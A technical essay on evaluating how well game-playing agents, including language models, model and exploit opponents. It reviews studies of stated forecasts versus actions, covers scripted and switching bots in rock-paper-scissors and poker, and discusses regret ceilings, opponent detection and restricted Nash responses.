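GPT-4 probably failed the original test partly because it could not reason before answering. According to Akata and colleagues' 2023 preprint, it had to answer with a single token. Newer models often reason before they answer and may predict the opponent's move without being asked, so evaluators should repeat the test before applying the result to them.

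Akata and colleagues' other main game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, would be a poor choice for this kind of test, because a game can show whether an agent uses its forecast only if different forecasts have different best responses. In their version, defecting earns 10 points instead of 8 if the opponent cooperates, and 5 instead of 0 if the opponent defects, so defecting is the best response to any forecast. GPT-4 never cooperated again with a bot that defected once and then always cooperated, but this does not show that it failed to notice the bot had changed. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 exactly what the bot would do, it still defected in every round, as a player who wants the most points should.

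### Stated beliefs in five games

Kingston and colleagues made the same comparison at every decision in Kuhn poker, Leduc, Liar's Dice, Goofspiel and Dark Hex. Each of their three language models faced four opponents: a bot that always bets, a program trained by playing itself, an equilibrium player, and a player that computes best responses assuming its opponent plays an equilibrium. After each action, they used a separate prompt to ask the model for the probabilities of what the opponent was hiding, such as its card or die. This prompt did not include the action the model had just chosen.

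Kingston and colleagues measured how far each stated belief was from the equilibrium posterior, the correct belief if the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. They also measured how much probability the model gave to actions that were best responses to its stated belief. The table gives the results without memory at temperature zero, along with the errors of two trivial programs. One always outputs equal probabilities, and the other computes the correct belief at its first decision of the hand and never revises it.

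| Model | Error of stated belief | Error of equal probabilities | Error of first belief, never revised | Actions that fit the stated belief | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.250 | 0.353 | 0.175 | 53% | 38% |
| OLMo | 0.283 | 0.349 | 0.180 | 39% | 36% |
| Mistral | 0.288 | 0.342 | 0.167 | 43% | 38% |

All three models did better than assigning equal probabilities, but worse than the program that never revises its belief. This is a poor result, especially since the prompt explained how to update the belief in three steps. The averages also make the models look better at updating than they are, because many decisions come at the start of a hand, when there is little or nothing to update. At later decisions, the models' errors rose to between 0.42 and 0.43, about the same as for a belief that never changes.

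OLMo's actions match its stated beliefs only slightly more often than chance. The chance rate ranges from 50% in Kuhn poker, where there are two actions, to 12% in Liar's Dice, where there may be a dozen. Qwen's actions in Liar's Dice matched its stated beliefs 44% of the time, which is low but more than three times the chance rate. OLMo's 52% in Kuhn poker is no better than guessing.

Some of this agreement is accidental. Some models chose the same action whatever they saw, so their actions could not depend on their beliefs, even when the two matched. Excluding cases where the equilibrium player's most likely action was also constant, the action should have varied in 38 combinations of model, game and opponent. In 10 of them, the model's action never varied. Nine of those were in poker: OLMo against all four opponents in Kuhn and one in Leduc, and Mistral against all four in Leduc.

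Kingston and colleagues therefore also separately analysed the combinations where the model's action responded to the situation at more than half of its decisions. In these, agreement was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen (12 combinations), 17 points above for Mistral (4) and 4 points below for OLMo (4). So Qwen and Mistral acted on something related to what they stated, though far from consistently.

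### Why a correct belief can count as an error

The equilibrium posterior is the wrong standard for a test of opponent modelling, because a weak bot's actions give different evidence about its cards than an equilibrium player's do. Suppose the agent holds the queen in Kuhn poker and the opponent bets. An equilibrium player bets with the king three times as often as with the jack, so the equilibrium posterior gives the jack a probability of 1/4. The bot that always bets is equally likely to have either card. An agent that has worked this out will say 1/2, and its error against the equilibrium posterior will be 0.25, the same as Qwen's average error.

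Kingston and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their belief prompt, they told the model to assume an unexploitable opponent, so a model that followed the prompt would also have ignored whatever it had learned about the bot.

The limit also makes their results with memory hard to interpret. When the models could see a transcript of recent hands, the average error of their stated beliefs rose from 0.25 to 0.30 for Qwen, from 0.28 to 0.34 for OLMo and from 0.29 to 0.36 for Mistral. The models may have become worse at the task, or some of their beliefs may have moved towards what the weaker opponents really held. The averages with memory also include more combinations of game and opponent, which could explain part of the rise.

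### Scoring beliefs against the bot's own script

With a scripted opponent, the evaluator can compute the correct belief exactly. If the bot takes action $b_i$ with probability $\beta(b_i \mid D)$ when it holds cards $D$, and $p(D)$ is the probability of those cards given what the agent holds, the true posterior after the bot's actions is

$$\mu(D) = \frac{p(D)\,\prod_i \beta(b_i \mid D)}{\sum_{D'} p(D')\,\prod_i \beta(b_i \mid D')} .$$

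In the example, the agent holds the queen, so the bot is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. The bot bets with either card, so $\mu$ still gives each a probability of 1/2. Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, so an agent that gives the jack probability $q$ expects to earn $4q - 2$ by calling and −1 by folding. It should call if $q$ is above 1/4.

| Stated chance of the jack | Action | Error against the equilibrium posterior | Error against the true posterior | Does the action fit the belief? | Chips lost |
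|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Calls | 0.25 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| 1/4 | Folds | 0 | 0.25 | Yes | 1 |
| 1/2 | Folds | 0.25 | 0 | No | 1 |

The agent in the second row misreads the bot and loses a chip on average each time, but it is perfect by the equilibrium standard because it states the equilibrium posterior and folding is one of the two best responses to it. The agent in the third row reads the bot correctly but doesn't act on that reading. Distinguishing these two failures requires comparing each agent's stated posterior with the true one.

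A weak bot also makes the comparison between belief and action more reliable. At equilibrium, calling and folding are equally good for an agent with the queen. If the agent puts its chance of winning at 24% it should fold, and at 26% it should call, though the choice is worth only 0.04 chips in either case. Against the bot that always bets, an agent with a correct belief expects calling to be better by a full chip, so small errors in the stated belief don't change the best response.

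The best response can depend on what the bot will do next as well as on its hidden card. For example, if an agent in the second seat holds the jack against the bot that always checks or folds, betting after the bot checks wins 1 chip, while checking loses 1. Kingston and colleagues' method values the rest of the hand as if both players followed the equilibrium strategy. If that strategy bluffs as often as possible in the first seat, and the agent correctly states that the bot is equally likely to hold the queen or the king, the method values the bet at −1.5 chips and counts it as a mistake. The evaluator should instead ask the agent how likely the bot is to fold and use that forecast to find the best response.

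### Whether the stated forecast drives the play

An agent whose action doesn't match its forecast isn't necessarily ignoring what it knows. Kingston and colleagues point out that their models may have acted on a different belief from the one they stated. Different instructions in the two prompts could have caused this. Using the same description in both prompts would remove that explanation, but a model could still produce a forecast only because it was asked for one.

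Agreement between forecast and action is ambiguous too, because an agent may choose an action first and then state a forecast that justifies it. Asking for the forecast in a separate copy of the conversation that omits the action makes this less likely. It also keeps the question from affecting later play.

Akata and colleagues' results show that such an effect can be large. An evaluator can measure it by running three versions of the match: one with no questions, one where a separate copy of the agent answers the questions, and one where the agent states a forecast before each move and keeps it in view. If the agent scores higher in the third version, it could make useful forecasts but did not fully use them on its own. The evaluator can also replace the agent's forecast with a false one and check whether its next move follows the false forecast.

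The same questions apply to notes that agents write for themselves. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet play 100-hand sessions of Texas hold'em and keep notes on each other. The notes looked sophisticated and included predictions, for example that an opponent who checks after betting is probably weak. But only 55% of the 56 descriptions of opponents that Lin and Hou checked were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from the rest of the table, which is not significantly better than chance. More emphatic descriptions did tend to be about players who differed more.

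Agents also changed their play more after writing a description than agents without memory did at arbitrary points in a session, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). All the players were copies of the same model, so there may have been few real differences to describe. If the opponent were a scripted bot, evaluators could check the descriptions against its exact script, as they could with the hypotheses that agents write about rock-paper-scissors bots.

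### Reading forecasts from a model's internal states

Researchers can also look for a forecast inside the model instead of asking for one. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu did this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) with three open-weight models of 20 to 70 billion parameters. In one test, the models repeatedly played games with two options per player against a scripted opponent with biased frequencies, which chose each option with a fixed, hidden probability.

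A model turns each token of its prompt into long lists of numbers, called its internal states. Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple regression, to predict the opponent's probabilities from the internal states at the last token before the model chose its action. They tested the probe on games left out of its training. For comparison, they also asked the models in words for the opponent's probabilities.

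The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five tasks, including estimating the opponent's move probabilities. A low score for a stated forecast may therefore underestimate how much information the model holds about its opponent. However, the opponent's probabilities are close to simple move frequencies, and a linear predictor trained directly on the move history estimated them nearly as well as the probe did. The probe's success in this task may show little more than that the model keeps a record of the moves. The linear predictor did no better than about chance at finding a game's equilibrium or identifying which of two types the opponent was, so the probe results on those tasks are stronger evidence that the model infers something from the moves.

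Sobotka and colleagues then calculated what each model would have earned by playing a best response to the probe's forecast. In about 95% of games, this was more than the model actually earned. Llama 3.1, the largest of the three models, closed only 34% of the gap in earnings between random play and a best response to the opponent's true strategy. Acting on the probe's forecast would have closed 96% of the remaining gap. The models would also have earned more by acting on their own stated forecasts.

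Some of this shortfall comes from failing to compare payoffs rather than from failing to use a forecast. If the payoffs in a two-option game are independent random numbers, then in half of all games one option is better whatever the opponent does. A model needs no forecast to choose correctly in these games, so if it picks the worse option, it has failed to compare payoffs. Reporting these games separately would show how much of the loss comes from ignoring the opponent.

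To test whether the internal forecasts affect play, Sobotka and colleagues altered the models' internal states in the direction that the probe associated with a different opponent strategy. This had a weak effect, moving the models' play closer to how they would play against such an opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. Writing the probe's forecast into the prompt changed the models' actions much more, but did not reliably increase their earnings. GPT-4's improvement in Battle of the Sexes may have depended on how easy that game is, since the best response to a forecast is to copy the predicted move. Akata and colleagues also instructed GPT-4 to think through the outcomes, whereas Sobotka and colleagues, in their standard prompt, asked only for the letter of the chosen action.

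Forecasts can also deteriorate during a match. In games where the opponent was one of two types, the models' internal forecasts at first changed after each move by about as much as Bayes' rule requires, but later they changed too little. By round 10, the correlation between the actual and correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value. Evaluators should therefore ask for forecasts throughout a match.

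An agent can play well without a forecast that a probe can find. In the hardest version of the task, the models had to work out the opponent's type from its payoffs, and the probes identified the type least accurately. Yet the larger models chose the best response more often in this version than in the easier ones. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have chosen their actions directly from the move history and their own payoffs, without first identifying the opponent's type.

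## Opponents that change during the match

A bot that keeps the same weakness throughout a match can show that an agent learns, but not whether the agent notices when its model has gone out of date or how it copes with an opponent that is learning about it in turn. Real opponents change their play and also learn about the agent. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes a poker player who starts out very cautious, then turns aggressive once he suspects that others are about to exploit his caution. He may not have meant to be cautious. After a run of bad cards, he may realise that he looks cautious to the other players and change his play.

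### Four kinds of change

| Kind of change | Example | Complication for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled switch | Favours scissors for 100 rounds, then paper | The agent may learn the schedule |
| Switch triggered by losses | Changes its favourite move once it is 10 points down | Better agents trigger more switches |
| Tracking the agent's habits | Plays the move that beats the agent's most frequent one | The bot's weakness depends on how the agent plays |
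| Sequence of opponents without announced boundaries | A calling station takes over from a maniac between two hands | The agent may or may not have met the newcomer before |

Scheduled switches are the easiest to score because every agent faces the same change at the same time. Randomizing the length of each phase prevents the agent from learning when to expect the next switch.

If the bot switches strategy after losing a set number of points, the agent's success affects when, or whether, it faces the switch. For example, a bot might play scissors 60% of the time until it is 10 points down. An agent that always plays rock triggers the switch after 25 rounds on average. In about four out of five 100-round matches, an agent that chooses moves uniformly at random never triggers the switch, so it doesn't have to recover from one.

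The OpenSpiel rock-paper-scissors population that Lanctot and colleagues describe includes several bots that change how they play during a match. ADDSHIFTBOT3 has a bias that depends on both players' last moves, and it shifts the bias when it is losing. PHASENBOTT and three other contest entries each have a fixed set of strategies and use whichever is currently the most profitable. DRIFTBOT's bias depends on the opponent's last move and grows during the match. ANTIROTNBOT looks for rotations in the opponent's play and exploits them. In poker, the program that Maîtrepierre, Mary and Munos describe in *Adaptive play in Texas Hold'em Poker* chooses among several basic strategies using UCB, a rule that favours strategies that have done well or have seldom been tried.

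### A switch from scissors to paper

A bot might play scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each for 100 rounds, then swap the frequencies of scissors and paper. The agent counts all the bot's moves and plays whatever beats the most common one. By round 100 it has seen about 60 scissors and 20 papers, and it has won about 40 points by playing rock.

After the switch, the agent loses 0.4 points a round by playing rock. In the agent's count, paper gains on scissors by 0.4 a round, so paper needs about 100 rounds to catch up. By then the agent has lost the 40 points it had won. If the first phase had lasted 500 rounds, the agent would have needed about 500 rounds to recover.

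Part of this delay comes from responding only to the opponent's most common move. An agent that calculates the best response to all three counts switches to scissors about 50 rounds after the change. By then it has seen 70 scissors, 50 papers and 30 rocks, so always playing rock or always playing scissors would have earned 20 points over the match so far. The agent still loses 20 of its 40 points before switching.

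A simple remedy is a sliding window, where the agent counts only the opponent's last $w$ moves. Paper then overtakes scissors in the count about $w/2$ rounds after the switch. The table shows the effect for the agent that plays whatever beats the opponent's most common move. An agent told about the switch would score 0.4 a round by playing scissors, which is 0.8 more than it would score by continuing to play rock.

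| Rounds the agent counts | Rounds until it switches | Points lost through the delay | Extra points lost per 1,000 rounds if the bot never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Last 30 | 15 | 12 | 5 |
| Last 10 | 5 | 4 | 66 |

The last column shows the points an agent loses by ignoring older moves. Against a bot that always favours scissors, an agent that looks only at the bot's last ten moves picks the wrong reply in about 11% of rounds. Compared with a window of 30, a window of 10 saves 8 points per switch but loses 61 more points per 1,000 rounds, so it scores higher overall only if the bot switches more often than about every 130 rounds.

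An agent can also keep its full count and watch for signs of a change. Suppose it knows that the bot favours either scissors or paper. While it believes the bot favours scissors, it keeps a tally, adding one when the bot plays paper and subtracting one when the bot plays scissors, but never going below zero. If the tally reaches 6, the agent concludes that the bot has switched to paper.

After a real switch, the tally takes about 14 rounds on average to reach 6, and the agent loses 11 points. Against a bot that never changes, the tally reaches 6 by chance about once in 2,700 rounds. The agent then plays scissors until a matching tally for the other direction corrects it. It loses about 5.5 points each time this happens, or 2 points per 1,000 rounds. With a threshold of 4, the agent would notice a real switch after about 9 rounds but raise a false alarm about every 290 rounds.

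The detector does slightly better than the 30-round window on both measures, partly because it is given the two possible styles in advance. An agent without that information would have to start a new count after each alarm to learn the new style.

### Measuring recovery

The first measure is the number of rounds from the switch until the agent's expected payoff passes the halfway point between the equilibrium baseline and the new ceiling, which is 0.2 a round in the example.

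The second measure is the loss during the delay. The evaluator adds up the agent's shortfall from the new ceiling over a set number of rounds after the switch. Two agents may recover equally fast and still lose different amounts. An agent that plays uniformly while it is unsure falls 0.4 a round short of the ceiling, while one that keeps playing rock falls 0.8 short.

To measure false alarms, the evaluator runs matches of the same length against a bot that never switches and counts how often the agent abandons a reply that was working. Without these matches, an agent that changes its reply every few rounds could seem to detect switches quickly. The evaluator can also ask the agent to forecast the bot's moves in the rounds around a switch, to see whether an agent that keeps playing rock has detected the change.

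The fourth measure is how much the agent saves when an earlier opponent returns. The evaluator can run one match in which the bot favours scissors, then paper, then scissors again, and another in which it favours rock, then paper, then scissors. The last switch is the same in both, but only in the first match has the agent met the last style before. If $L_{\text{return}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$ are the losses after that switch, the saving is

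$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{return}}}{L_{\text{new}}}.$$

An agent can show a saving without recognising the opponent. With phases of 100 rounds, the agent that counts every move has seen about 80 scissors and 80 papers by the time scissors returns, so it goes back to rock almost at once. In the other match it has seen only 40 scissors and needs about 100 rounds. The saving is large because the agent keeps its counts from the first phase, which also made it slow to respond to the first switch. Evaluators should report the saving together with the time the agent took to respond to the first switch.

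### Which ceiling to use when the bot switches

When a bot switches strategies on a schedule, its moves don't depend on the agent, so the ceiling on the agent's winnings is easy to compute. This ceiling can be defined as either the most an agent could win by playing the best response in each phase or the most it could win with a single strategy for the whole match.

In the example, with 100 rounds of each style, an agent that follows the switch perfectly earns 80 points. The best single strategy is to play scissors throughout, which breaks even in the first phase and wins 40 points in the second. The agent that beats the most common move wins 40 points and loses 40, ending at zero.

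Many researchers use the lower figure. The slides for Fu (2022), in *Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents*, define an agent's regret over $T$ episodes as

$$R_T = \max_{x} \sum_{j=1}^{T} \bigl[u(x, y_j) - u(x_j, y_j)\bigr],$$

where $y_j$ is the opponent's strategy in episode $j$ and $x_j$ is the agent's. Because $x$ has to stay the same throughout, an agent that follows the switch perfectly has a regret of −40. If the three rotated bots that favour scissors, rock and paper follow one another for 100 rounds each, no single strategy earns anything, so an agent that plays uniformly has zero regret. Measured against the best response in each phase, the same agent has missed 120 points.

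*Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously* (2026) looks for one learning rule that does well against both the best fixed action and the changing best action. It treats the comparison with each fixed action as a separate goal and adds one more goal for the comparison with the changing best action. *Adversarial Bandits against Arbitrary Strategies* (2025) compares the learner with a benchmark that may change its action a limited number of times, and the learner isn't told how many. For a test of opponent modelling, the score from the best response in each phase is a more useful ceiling than the score from the best fixed action, because an agent can reach the latter without ever noticing a switch.

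### Choosing among known opponents

An agent that has met several opponents before can store a good reply to each and only has to work out which one it is facing. *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (2015) introduced a general method for this. Before the test, the agent learns what it should expect to observe when it uses each stored strategy in each known situation. During the test it keeps a probability for each situation, updates it after every observation and picks a strategy accordingly. In a game, the situations are the known opponents. If $\beta_t(k)$ is the probability that the agent is facing opponent $k$ and $o_t$ is what it observed in round $t$, then

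$$\beta_t(k) \;\propto\; P(o_t \mid k)\,\beta_{t-1}(k).$$

*Bayesian Policy Reuse* compares the method with UCB1, which learns only from the payoffs of its past choices. Bayesian policy reuse can also learn from the opponent's moves, even in rounds where the payoff gives little information. It looks for the best strategy in its stored set, so the strategies in that set limit how well it can do.

In this basic form, the method assumes that the opponent never changes, so it has the same problem as the agent that counts everything. Suppose the agent's candidate opponents are the scissors bot and the paper bot. Each time the opponent plays scissors, the odds in favour of the scissors bot triple, and each time it plays paper, they fall to a third of their previous value. After 100 rounds against the scissors bot, the odds are typically around $3^{40}$ to 1. If the paper bot then takes over, the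 odds take about 100 rounds to return to even.

The agent can correct this by assuming a small chance of a switch in every round. If it assumes 1%, the probability it assigns to the paper bot never falls much below 1%, however long the scissors bot plays. The odds then reverse once the agent has seen a few more papers than scissors, which takes about ten rounds.

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) lists several methods for opponents that switch between strategies. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) keeps a running estimate of the opponent model's error and infers a switch when the error rises. This doesn't require a description of the new opponent, but it detects only changes that make the agent's predictions worse. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) extends policy reuse to opponents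 that reason about the agent's own strategy.

### Greedy when sure, conservative when uncertain

Fu, Tian and colleagues (2022) argue that sorting opponents into separate types is a mistake, because a new opponent may resemble several of them. Before the test, their method, GSCU, learns from examples to describe each opponent's strategy by a short list of numbers, called an embedding. It also trains a single network that takes an embedding as input and plays a best response to the opponent it describes. During the test, GSCU estimates the current opponent's embedding from its play, so it can respond to an opponent that falls between two familiar ones.

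The estimate may be wrong, especially just after a switch, so GSCU also has a fixed, conservative strategy. It chooses between the two strategies according to how well each has been doing, using an algorithm for adversarial bandits, which are repeated choices whose payoffs may change in any way. Fu and colleagues show that in theory this gives a better bound on regret than always using either strategy.

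GSCU was tested in Kuhn poker and a pursuit game, in four settings. In three of them, the opponent changes after a fixed number of episodes. All the opponents come from the training set in the "seen" setting, none do in the "unseen" setting, and the third setting mixes the two. In the fourth, the agent faces a single opponent that keeps training by reinforcement learning. The published code includes five starting points for that opponent.

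Fu and colleagues report that GSCU did better than earlier methods. The four settings are also a good template for evaluators, since a fall in score between "seen" and "unseen" shows how much an agent depends on having met its opponents before. Total earnings alone would not show whether GSCU gained by identifying new opponents quickly or by playing safely until it had identified them. An evaluator could separate the two by running the conservative strategy alone through the same sequence and recording which strategy GSCU chose after each switch.

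### Evolved poker players that settled on an average

One of the clearest results on opponents that change during the match comes from no-limit hold'em. Li and Miikkulainen used a genetic algorithm to produce neural networks that adapt to their opponents in *Evolving Adaptive Poker Players for Effective Opponent Exploitation* (2017). They followed it with *Dynamic Adaptation and Opponent Exploitation in Computer Poker* (2018). Xun Li describes the programs, which he calls ASHE, in full in *Opponent Modeling and Exploitation in Poker Using Evolved Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018).

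The first version had one network that remembered the whole match and another that started afresh each hand. Li evolved a population of 50 players for 250 generations against four rule-based bots:

- the Scared Limper folds to almost any raise;
- the Calling Machine never folds;
- the Hothead Maniac bluffs constantly;
- the Candid Statistician bets according to the strength of its hand.

He scored each player's winnings from a bot relative to the most that any player won from it. Otherwise, players that specialised in beating the bots that lost the most would have taken over the population.

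The best players from 21 separate runs won an average of 40.4 big blinds a hand from the Calling Machine, while the near-equilibrium program Slumbot won 2.8. Against the Hothead Maniac, they won 36.2 and Slumbot won 5.0. They lost 0.43 big blinds a hand when they played Slumbot itself.

The second version keeps a table of statistics for every sequence of bets, including how often the opponent eventually folded and how strong its cards were at showdown. Two networks use these statistics to estimate how likely the opponent is to fold and how likely the agent is to win a showdown. A simple rule then picks the action with the highest expected winnings. This version broke even against a newer Slumbot, while the first version lost 0.27 big blinds a hand to it.

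Li then tested the second version against a bot that had not appeared in its training and that switched at random among the four styles every 50 hands. Every 50 hands, he froze the program's strategy and measured how much it won against the style the bot had just used and against the switching bot as a whole. The table gives the results for one 500-hand match, in big blinds per hand.

| After hand | Style in the last 50 hands | Won from that style | Won from the switching bot |
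|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Scared Limper | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | Hothead Maniac | 22.2 | 4.9 |
| 150 | Calling Machine | 21.7 | 5.7 |
| 200 | Candid Statistician | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| 250 | Hothead Maniac | 18.9 | 8.5 |
| 300 | Scared Limper | 1.0 | 8.9 |
| 350 | Candid Statistician | 3.1 | 9.2 |
| 400 | Calling Machine | 17.0 | 9.1 |
| 450 | Candid Statistician | 3.7 | 9.2 |
| 500 | Hothead Maniac | 17.6 | 8.9 |

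By hand 250, the program was winning about four times as much from the switching bot as Slumbot was, but the third column shows that it was not following the switches. Each time the Hothead Maniac returned, the program did worse against it than before, and the same happened with the Calling Machine. Li concludes that the program settled on one strategy that did well against the average of the four styles, rather than switching strategy when the bot did or returning to the replies it had found earlier.

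This is close to a fixed pool response, except that the program worked it out during the match. The probable reason is that the statistics give every hand of the match equal weight, so after a few hundred hands the latest 50 make little difference.

The average strategy won much less than it could have. In separate matches with the four bots, players of the first version had won an average of 21.8 big blinds a hand, more than twice what the second version won from the switching bot. Those players had evolved against the same bots and had up to 500 hands to settle on a reply to each. Fifty hands gives a player less time, but the styles are easy to tell apart. A single fold, for example, rules out the Calling Machine.

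In matches between the first and second versions of ASHE, both programs changed their play drastically in the early hands as each tried to exploit the other, and their strategies settled after a few hundred hands.

### Agents that learn from the match history

Newer agents often adapt without a separate detector. *StratFormer* is a transformer that reads the history of actions. During training, it first learns to identify patterns in the opponent's behaviour while playing an equilibrium strategy, then gradually shifts towards exploiting those patterns. Such a network can learn from its training matches how much weight to give old rounds. If its training opponents never changed strategy, nothing in those matches would have taught it to discount old rounds.

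Language models that read a transcript must also decide how much to rely on old rounds, with no training for the particular match. To test this, an evaluator can pause a match 20 rounds after the opponent switches strategy, then give one copy of the agent the full transcript and another only the last 20 rounds. If the second copy chooses the right reply more often, the old rounds are making the agent's choices worse. A running summary such as "scissors in 64 of 120 rounds" would hide the switch from any agent.

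Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, studied language-model agents whose opponents learn at the same time. Each agent follows a short list of written rules, and a second model proposes changes to the list after each generation of play. An agent's payoff can rise because its opponents have become weaker, even if its new rules are no better. Zhang and colleagues therefore save past versions of the opponents. They run the proposed and current lists against the same saved opponents, with the same random draws, and adopt the proposed list only if it earns more by a set margin.

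One of the two games was an auction with four bidders, where in equilibrium each bidder bids 75% of what the item is worth to them. The agents started with a rule of bidding 90%. After 15 generations, agents that used this test could still gain an average of 0.010 by switching to better replies found by a search, compared with 0.049 for agents that revised their rules without the test. In the other game, where competing firms choose how much to produce, the agents ended slightly closer to equilibrium with the test (a distance of 0.065) than without it (0.077).

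These results show how close the agents came to equilibrium, but not whether they could exploit an opponent. Evaluators can still borrow the method by saving copies of a learning opponent at several points in a match, computing an exact best response to each copy, and checking whether the agent's strategy at that point suited the opponent.

### The ceiling against a bot that reacts

When a bot reacts to the agent, the best response in a given round may not be the best move for the match, because it also affects how the bot plays later. To find the ceiling, the evaluator has to plan over the whole match. Let $h$ be the history of both players' moves before round $t$, and $y(b \mid h)$ the probability that the bot plays $b$ after that history. The most the agent can expect to win from round $t$ onwards is

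$$V_t(h) = \max_a \sum_b y(b \mid h)\,\bigl[A_{ab} + V_{t+1}(h,a,b)\bigr],$$

and the ceiling for the match is the value before the first round.

There are too many histories to do this directly. Ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors have 9^10 possible histories, or about 3.5 billion. The calculation becomes manageable if the bot's rule depends on only part of the history. A bot that uses only the number of times the agent has played each move can be in just 501,501 situations after 1,000 rounds.

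For more complicated bots, evaluators can instead use trained exploiters to estimate the highest achievable score, as Lanctot and colleagues did. Their exploiters saw at most the last ten rounds, so the estimate could be much too low for a bot that responds to something the agent did hundreds of rounds earlier.

Planning matters less if the bot's rule involves no chance. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that knows such a rule can win every round, so its maximum score is 1 per round. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) shows how quickly an agent could reach that score. The agent starts with a list of candidate rules, predicts the move that most of them imply, and deletes every rule that got the opponent's move wrong. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the list, so an agent with 1,000 candidates makes at most nine mistakes. This works only if the true rule is on the list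 and the bot never departs from it, since a single departure would make the agent delete the true rule.

With a random bot, calculating the gain one round at a time can put the ceiling far too high. Suppose a bot favours scissors until it is 10 points down, then plays uniformly at random for the rest of the match. In its first phase, rock earns 0.4 points a round, which would put the ceiling at 400 points over 1,000 rounds. But no agent can average more than 10 points a match, because the bot stops being exploitable once the agent is 10 points ahead. Measured against the 400-point ceiling, a perfect player would appear to have captured only 2.5% of the available gain.

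Estimates of how much an agent can win can also be too low. Suppose a bot plays uniformly at random for 50 rounds while it records the agent's moves. In each of the next 50 rounds, it picks one of the recorded moves at random and plays whatever beats it. Every move earns zero on average in the first half, so an agent that considers one round at a time has no reason to prefer any of them. If the agent plays uniformly, the bot will play close to uniformly in the second half too, and there will be little to win. An agent that plans ahead can play rock in all of the first 50 rounds without lowering its expected score. The bot then plays paper in every remaining round, and the agent wins all 50 with scissors.

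If an evaluator computed the ceiling from the bot's actual frequencies in each match, it would be near zero for the first agent and 50 for the second, so both could score close to 100%. The evaluator has to compute the ceiling from the bot's rule and use the same ceiling for every agent. If that isn't possible, it is safer to report points won and compare them with what a few reference agents win against the same bot.

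An opponent can use the same trick on an agent by showing it a weakness for a while and then punishing its attempt to exploit that weakness. Li and Huang did this when they audited their own agent.

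## Measuring the risk an agent takes when it exploits

An agent that always plays rock has a capture rate of 100% against the bot that plays scissors 60% of the time, but an opponent who noticed the habit could win a point every round by always playing paper. The capture rate doesn't show this risk because the bot never takes advantage of the habit, so evaluators also have to compute the agent's exploitability.

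An agent that leaves equilibrium play usually exposes itself to some loss, but two strategies that win the same amount from a bot can expose the agent to very different losses. The table shows five strategies against the 60% scissors bot.

| Rock, paper, scissors | Earned per round | Capture rate | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 7/12, 1/12, 4/12 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.25 |
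| 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 0.27 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 100% | 1 |

The third strategy is to toss a coin each round to decide between rock and a random move. It wins as much as the second strategy but is twice as exploitable. The fourth strategy wins more than the third and is less exploitable. The second and fourth do better because they hedge with scissors, which beats paper, the move that beats rock. Scissors also breaks even against this bot, while paper loses 0.4 a round.

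The gain-exploitability frontier gives the most that a strategy can earn against a particular bot at each level of exploitability $\varepsilon$. For the 60% scissors bot it is

$$F(\varepsilon) = \begin{cases} 0.8\,\varepsilon & \text{if } \varepsilon \le \tfrac13, \\ 0.2 + 0.2\,\varepsilon & \text{if } \varepsilon \ge \tfrac13. \end{cases}$$

The first third of a point of exploitability buys 0.27 points a round, and the other two thirds buy only 0.13 more.

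### Restricted Nash response

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced a practical way to find strategies on the frontier, called restricted Nash response. The agent needs a model $m$ of its opponent's strategy and a number $p$ between 0 and 1 that represents how much it trusts the model. It then solves an altered game in which, on each hand, the opponent must follow $m$ with probability $p$ and may otherwise play freely. Chance determines which case applies before the hand begins, and only the opponent sees the result. The agent's strategy in an equilibrium of this game is the restricted Nash response.

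When the opponent plays freely, it holds the agent to its worst case, $v - \varepsilon(x)$. The agent therefore chooses the strategy $x$ that maximizes

$$p\,u(x,m) + (1-p)\,\bigl[v - \varepsilon(x)\bigr].$$

The agent plays an equilibrium strategy when $p$ is 0 and a best response to the model when $p$ is 1. With an exact model of the 60% scissors bot, the agent plays each move equally often for any $p$ below 5/9. Between 5/9 and 5/6 it plays rock two thirds of the time and scissors one third, and above 5/6 it always plays rock. These three strategies are the corners of the frontier. The strategies between the first two corners, such as the one in the table's second row, are optimal only when $p$ is exactly 5/9.

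The free opponent knows that the agent is trying to exploit the model. Milec and colleagues point out that this makes the problem harder than finding a best response to a blend of the model and an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to such a blend is to play rock every time, even if only 1% of the blend is the scissors bot.

Johanson and colleagues prove that a restricted Nash response with exploitability $\varepsilon$ earns at least as much against the model as any other strategy that is no more exploitable. The formula shows why, since a strategy that earned more without being more exploitable would have a higher total. The formula also limits the risk. If $B$ is the most that an equilibrium strategy earns against the model, then

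$$\varepsilon(x) \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\bigl[u(x,m) - B\bigr].$$

At $p = 1/2$, for example, the agent never risks more per hand than it expects to gain over equilibrium play if its model is right.

### Best responses that lose to everyone else

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They recorded seven poker programs, typically for 5 million hands each, and built a model of each from how often it took each action. They then computed a best response and a restricted Nash response to each model in a simplified version of the game. For the restricted responses, they chose $p$ so that the exploitability came to about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. (The small bet is the fixed bet size in the first two betting rounds, and a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths of it per hand.)

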